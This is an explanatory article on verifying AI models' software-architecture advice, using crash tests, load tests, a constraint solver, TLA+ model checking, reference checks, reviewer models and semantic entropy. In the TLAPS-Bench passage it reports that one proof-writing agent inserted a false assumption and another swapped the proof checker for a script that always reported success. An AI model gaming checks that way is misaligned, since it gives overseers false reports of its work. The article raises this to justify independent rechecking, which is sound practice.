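In the online shop, the model claimed that Kafka's exactly-once setting stops customers from paying twice. If the claim is false, a crash at the wrong moment will leave two charges for one order, and an engineer can cause that crash on purpose:

1. Connect the payment service to a test version of the payment provider, so that no real money moves.
2. Add a ten-second pause to the service, after it charges the card and before it commits the transaction.
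3. Send one order for $40.
4. Kill the service during the pause, then restart it without the pause.
5. Count the charges in the provider's records.

The bad design produces two charges, and an engineer who believed the claim would count the same number as one who doubted it. The count has to come from the provider, because Kafka's topics will show one "paid" message whether the customer was charged once or twice.

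Without the pause, the test would depend on luck to crash the service in the gap. The shop takes an order every ten seconds and spends a tenth of a second in the gap, so a crash at a random moment falls there 1 percent of the time. A team that killed the service 50 times at random would have a 61 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing no double charge, and might conclude that the design was safe. It would need about 300 random kills for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

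The engineer should then repeat the test on the corrected design, which attaches an idempotency key to each order, and expect one charge. This second run also checks the test itself, because a crude imitation of the provider might merge any two charges to the same card and so show one charge for both designs.

Such a test probably takes someone who knows the service a few hours, but it covers only the event they had in mind. The corrected design passes if the service restarts within seconds. But Stripe may drop a key after 24 hours, so a service that stays down over a long weekend could still charge a customer again. Only a test with an expired key would reveal that.

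A model can help list such events, even if it gave the bad advice. *BrokenMath* showed that a model may try to prove a false statement when asked for a proof but refute it when asked for a disproof, so the engineer could ask it which crash would make a customer pay twice. If the model suggests a harmless crash, the team loses only the time it takes to run the test.

### Prototypes and load tests

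The refrigerator monitor needs a different test, because the doubtful claim is about capacity. At one reading every five minutes, 1,200 refrigerators produce 345,600 readings a day, or about 126 million a year. An engineer can load a year of made-up readings into PostgreSQL on one machine, then run the inspectors' report while adding four new readings a second. If the report finishes quickly enough, the team no longer has its main reason to use Cassandra.

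A prototype built only on Cassandra wouldn't reveal the mistake, because Cassandra would handle the load easily. The team also has to try the simpler alternative, and somebody has to ask for that prototype, because a model that has recommended one database will readily build the prototype on it.

Load tests of a whole system take more resources. Sahu and colleagues needed ten machines to take measurements for the hotel-booking application, but these settled only one of the five choices in the plan, and only for latency. The test couldn't show which option would be easiest to run, which was the architect's first priority in the original request.

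Sahu and colleagues argue that testing is often too expensive for whole designs, and sometimes impossible when the choice depends on hardware. A team can't measure a network card that the company hasn't bought unless it has an accurate simulation of the card. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Their plan for a training network filled six roles, such as load balancing and monitoring. Four candidates for each role would give 4,096 designs, which would take about 11 years to test at one a day.

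### A solver that names the conflict

Their tool, Kepler, rules out impossible combinations of components without building them. Experts write down what each component needs, what it conflicts with, and how it ranks against the alternatives for a given purpose. An architect adds the planned workload, the available hardware and a ranked list of priorities. Kepler passes this to Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true. It then returns either the design that best satisfies the priorities while meeting every requirement, or a report that no design meets them all.

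The descriptions are deliberately shallow. Kepler contains rules such as "this component needs a card with that feature" and rankings such as "this method has lower latency than that one". It doesn't model how a switch works or predict delays in milliseconds. Sahu and colleagues had experts describe more than 50 systems in this way.

In the plan for a training network, latency was the first priority and throughput the second. The solver chose RDMA, which lets one machine read and write another's memory directly, but had to reject PacketSpray, the highest-ranked way to spread traffic. Three facts ruled out using the two together:

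- RDMA requires every computer to have a card that supports it.
- PacketSpray requires every computer to have a card with a reordering buffer larger than 20.
- Every available card either lacks RDMA support or has a buffer of 10 or 20.

Together, the two components need a card that supports RDMA and has a buffer size above 20. Every card in the inventory lacks RDMA support or has a buffer size of 20 or less, so none meets both requirements.

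Z3 can return a set of conflicting statements, called an unsatisfiable core. Kepler splits these into smaller statements and runs the solver again to find a minimal set that still conflicts. A language model then puts the result into ordinary prose. The architect gets a short list of facts, and a specialist can confirm each one without understanding the rest of the design.

With PacketSpray excluded, three methods remained. The architect had required one at least as good as PLB, which eliminated ECMP. Conga and PLB tied on latency, but PLB ranked higher for ease of deployment. The machines also had enough processor capacity for PLB, so the solver chose it. Solving the whole problem took 0.9 seconds.

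The solver can also find how a change affects the rest of a design. The architect later added a second workload and then asked for an easy-to-deploy virtual switch. The solver replaced the monitoring system to free capacity on the network cards. It also replaced RDMA in both workloads, because the only hardware with enough capacity for the new plan didn't support it. A colleague reviewing a change to the virtual switch would have had little reason to check how the training machines exchange data.

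An architect could use the same method to check a model's advice. Kepler lets the user set some of the choices in advance and search for a design that includes them. If the user sets PacketSpray and RDMA because a model's advice included both, the solver will report the conflict, however persuasive the advice was.

But the solver checks designs only against the rules that people have given it. If nobody had recorded PacketSpray's buffer requirement, the pair would have passed. If an expert had written "20 or more" instead of "more than 20", a card with a buffer of exactly 20 could have passed. A false rule, such as the model's ban on using Linkerd with Docker, would have the opposite effect, silently removing a workable option from every design.

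Sahu and colleagues want experts to check every rule that a model writes, since many of the model's software properties were wrong or missing. Experts still have to read, but the reading is easier because each specialist judges one short statement about a component they know. Every later design can then reuse that statement. The main drawback is the time specialists need to write the rules and keep them current.

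Kepler takes the network layout and the number of machines as given, so it can't find that a different layout would be better. It also can't represent a component that changes the workload. For example, two ways of combining results during training produce different traffic, so the architect has to describe them as separate workloads.

### Trying every order of events

Kepler's rules describe which parts fit together, not what happens when one of them crashes halfway through a job. Kepler could catch the double charge only if somebody had written a rule that exactly-once processing does not cover outside calls. A formal specification can expose the error without that rule.

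In a formal specification, an engineer describes the states a system can be in, the steps that move it from one state to another, and a property that must always hold. Engineers often write specifications for distributed systems in the language TLA+. A program called a model checker then explores the possible sequences of steps. For the payment service, the steps could be charging the card, committing the transaction and crashing, and the property could be that no order has more than one charge. The model checker would find the sequence of a charge, a crash and another charge. The engineer has to include crashes in the specification but doesn't have to guess when one would do harm.

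Writing a specification of a large system used to take months. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that does it in 1.43 to 9.86 hours. The agents read a program's code, documentation and bug reports, and must give evidence for each property they infer. They record the running program's behaviour and revise the specification until it allows that behaviour. When the model checker finds a violation, the agents reproduce it in the real program by causing the same faults and choosing where to add delays, like the ten-second pause, to force the same order of events.

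Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new, in 48 open-source systems, including MongoDB and etcd. The researchers reported 89 bugs to the developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24 when the paper appeared. Model checking exposed 200 of the 249 bugs, through sequences with a median length of nine steps, and the agents found the rest while studying the code. One bug, present since 2021, could freeze programs that use a library supplied with the GCC compiler.

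Reproducing each violation in the real program guards against false alarms, because a misunderstanding in the specification won't make that program fail. The agents still have to decide what counts as a failure. In the Raft protocol, which keeps copies of data consistent, a committed entry must be saved to disk on most servers. MongoDB follows a similar protocol but can be configured to report an entry as committed once most servers hold it in memory, which is faster. The agents learned from the code's history that this was deliberate, so they checked a weaker property. Checking the textbook property would have flagged a defensible choice as a bug.

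A model checker usually explores a small version of the system, with perhaps three servers and a few requests, so it can miss a violation that occurs only in a larger one. A proof covers every case. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write proofs that a program could check. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, proving 31 of 70 properties. Its three attempts at each property cost $329 in total, or about $11 per property proved. Fifteen of the 31 proofs were for a single protocol, and it proved none of the properties of ZooKeeper, a widely used coordination service.

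While preparing the tasks, the researchers found 46 problems in the specifications themselves. MongoDB's specification wrongly allowed one transaction to read through two routers with different timestamps, so the transaction could see inconsistent data. Earlier model checking had worked as intended but missed this error because it included only one router.

A specification can also contain the misunderstanding it should expose. Suppose the engineer believes that Kafka's transaction covers the card charge, so they write the charge and the commit as a single step. The model checker will never try a crash between them and will report that no customer pays twice. Specula can catch such mistakes by comparing the specification with a running program, but no program exists at the design stage. The engineer could have a payments specialist read the list of steps, which is much shorter than a design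 document.

The property can be wrong too. If the engineer writes that Kafka never contains two "paid" messages for an order, the check will pass even though customers still pay twice. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) warns that a model checker can also pass a specification that asserts nothing. *TLA-Prover* (2026) guards against such empty properties by changing the property on purpose and requiring the model checker to find a violation. For the shop, the engineer could change "at most one charge" to "no charges", and the checker should report a violation as soon as the service charges a card. This wouldn't catch the mistake in the property about "paid" messages, which isn't empty but restricts messages instead of charges.

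*TLA-Prover* reports that fewer than one in ten attempts by a model without special training produced a specification that the model checker accepted. Specula did much better, probably in large part because it repeatedly checked and repaired its specifications, though it also used a strong model. A team that asks a chatbot for a specification and doesn't run it through a model checker can only look for errors by reading it.

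Agents that write proofs also need supervision. In *TLAPS-Bench*, one agent added a false assumption from which it could prove anything, and another replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. *TLAPS-Bench* therefore rechecked every proof in a fresh copy of the environment that the agents couldn't change. If agents write and run a team's tests, the team has the same reason to rerun them itself.

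### Following references to their source

Many claims in design advice are too small to justify an experiment, and an engineer can look them up. Asking the model for references makes this faster, but the references may mislead. Sahu and colleagues found that the references behind the wrong properties in their test were to poor sources or to pages that gave only part of the information.

An engineer who follows a reference can stop too early, after confirming that the page exists or contains the claim but before checking that it covers the case at hand. For example, the wrong answer about card charges could cite Confluent's announcement of exactly-once processing. Confluent knows Kafka well, and one sentence in the announcement seems to support the answer, but the limit on remote calls comes a paragraph later. A reader who searched the page only for the supporting sentence would accept the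 wrong answer.

A program can check that a page exists, and a model can find the passage that supposedly supports a claim. But only someone who knows what the team is building can decide whether that passage covers an outside payment provider. At five minutes each, checking the 45 software properties in Sahu and colleagues' test would take nearly four hours. A team with less time could start with the claims that would change its decision if they were false.

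Checking references also can't reveal what an answer leaves out. The model in that test omitted properties that the expert had listed, so there were no references to check for those. To find a missing constraint, an engineer has to read the component's documentation on limits and requirements, whether or not the model cited it.

### Models as reviewers

A second model can read a design in seconds and may point out a constraint the first one left out. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that models trained to criticise code, including one called CriticGPT, caught more bugs than people paid to review it. But the models also described bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms.

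False alarms matter more as errors become rarer. Suppose a design makes 100 claims, of which five are wrong. A reviewing model flags four of the five, but it also flags 10 percent of the 95 correct claims. The engineer then has about 13 or 14 warnings to investigate, and fewer than a third of them are justified. After a few designs like this, the engineer may start to skim the warnings as well. (These rates are invented. No study has measured them for architecture.)

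A reviewer that has to demonstrate a problem may raise far fewer false alarms. In *TLAPS-Bench*, agents could claim that a property was false if they gave a sequence of steps that violated it. Of roughly 2,070 failed attempts, only nine ended with an incorrect claim of this kind. Agents could run a model checker on a suspected violation before submitting it, which probably helped, but they may also have made few such claims. In a design review, the team could tell the second model to give the exact events that lead to a failure, such as a charge followed by a crash and a restart. An engineer can then try those events instead of judging whether the warning sounds right.

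A second model is less useful as a check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The evidence on how often models share mistakes is mixed. GPT-4o and its smaller version shared errors in the HDFS tests, but Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found little overlap between two models from different developers. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the factual questions to which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time.

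Both results can be right. GPT-4o and its smaller version come from the same company and probably had similar training, whereas Qwen and Llama come from different developers. The Llama model was also five times as large, so it may just have answered more questions correctly. Tan and colleagues also used a strict test, counting an error as shared only if the second model repeated it in every sample.

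Using a reviewer model from another developer is sensible for design advice, but the 9.6 percent figure is probably too optimistic. Tan and colleagues suggest that consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data, and different companies train their models on much of the same public text. For example, Kafka's and Confluent's own pages contain sentences that make exactly-once processing sound like protection against double charges.

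### Judging whole proposals

A good reviewer not only finds false statements but also judges which of two proposals is better, and there is little evidence that models can do this reliably when no test can settle the matter. The closest measurement is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and uses only scores in which the researchers had strong confidence.

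The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60 percent of the pairs. Another human researcher would agree with them in an estimated 77 percent. Random guessing would score between 40 and 60 percent about 19 times in 20, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks.

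These scores measure agreement with people, not whether the preferred research would have worked. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model had reasoned only briefly and couldn't search the web. The researchers and the model might have judged differently with more time and better tools.

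Discussion among the researchers, together with the restriction to confident scores, raised their estimated agreement from 53 to 68 percent before the final selection of pairs. Some disagreements arose only because one person had misread a proposal. Two architects who review a design separately and then compare notes could catch the same kind of mistake.

Models do much better when they can see results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model planned experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach the same score. This estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37 times for the model's advantage. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per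 run.

The two benchmarks differ too much to compare directly, and neither includes software architecture. But they suggest how to divide the work, because a model that is bad at choosing between two database proposals may still be very good at planning a load test, reading the measurements and deciding what to measure next.

### Asking the same model again

The easiest check uses only the model that gave the advice. An engineer can ask it the same question several times. Because a model picks its words partly at random, its answers will often differ if they are guesses. Counting different wordings would exaggerate the disagreement, because "24 hours" and "one day" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures how much the meaning varies.

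The method takes a set of answers to one question and uses a language program to sort them into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If *p*ₖ is the share of the answers in group *k*, the entropy is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Suppose an engineer asks a model ten times how long Stripe is certain to keep an idempotency key. Four answers say 24 hours, three say seven days and three say 30 days. The entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 1.09, which is a clear warning. Now suppose the engineer asks ten times whether the exactly-once setting prevents double charges, and every answer is yes, in different words. All ten fall into one group, so the entropy is zero, the best possible rating, even though the answer is wrong.

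A design answer contains many claims, so two long answers rarely mean exactly the same thing. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method to single claims. It takes 25 answers to the same prompt and sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. An engineer could use this on the few claims a decision depends on.

Tan and colleagues measured how badly the method fails when a model repeats the same wrong answer. They called an error consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all meant the same as the model's main answer. They scored each detection method by the chance that it would rate a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The table shows the range of scores across four small models and two sets of factual questions.

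| Method | Errors that varied | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy was the better method for detecting errors that varied, but the worse one for consistent errors. In most cases it was worse than guessing at detecting consistent errors, because they don't vary by definition, while right answers sometimes varied a little.

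By that definition, no measure of variation can detect a consistent error, so it matters more how common such errors are. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. If this also holds for current models, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of their errors. However, the study tested old models on trivia and school science.

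Tan and colleagues got better results by combining two detectors, one trained on a model's internal activity and one that used another model's activity as it read the same answer. This raised the score from 0.83 to 0.88 for consistent errors by a Qwen model on the science questions when the second model was a large Llama. Most engineers can't use this method with commercial models, because the companies don't give customers access to that internal activity.

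An engineer can ask the model a different question instead of repeating the same one. Ten repeats might all produce the answer that exactly-once processing prevents double charges. Asking how many times the customer pays if the service crashes just after charging the card might then produce the correct answer, "twice". If the answer is "once", the engineer can check that prediction against the payment provider's records.
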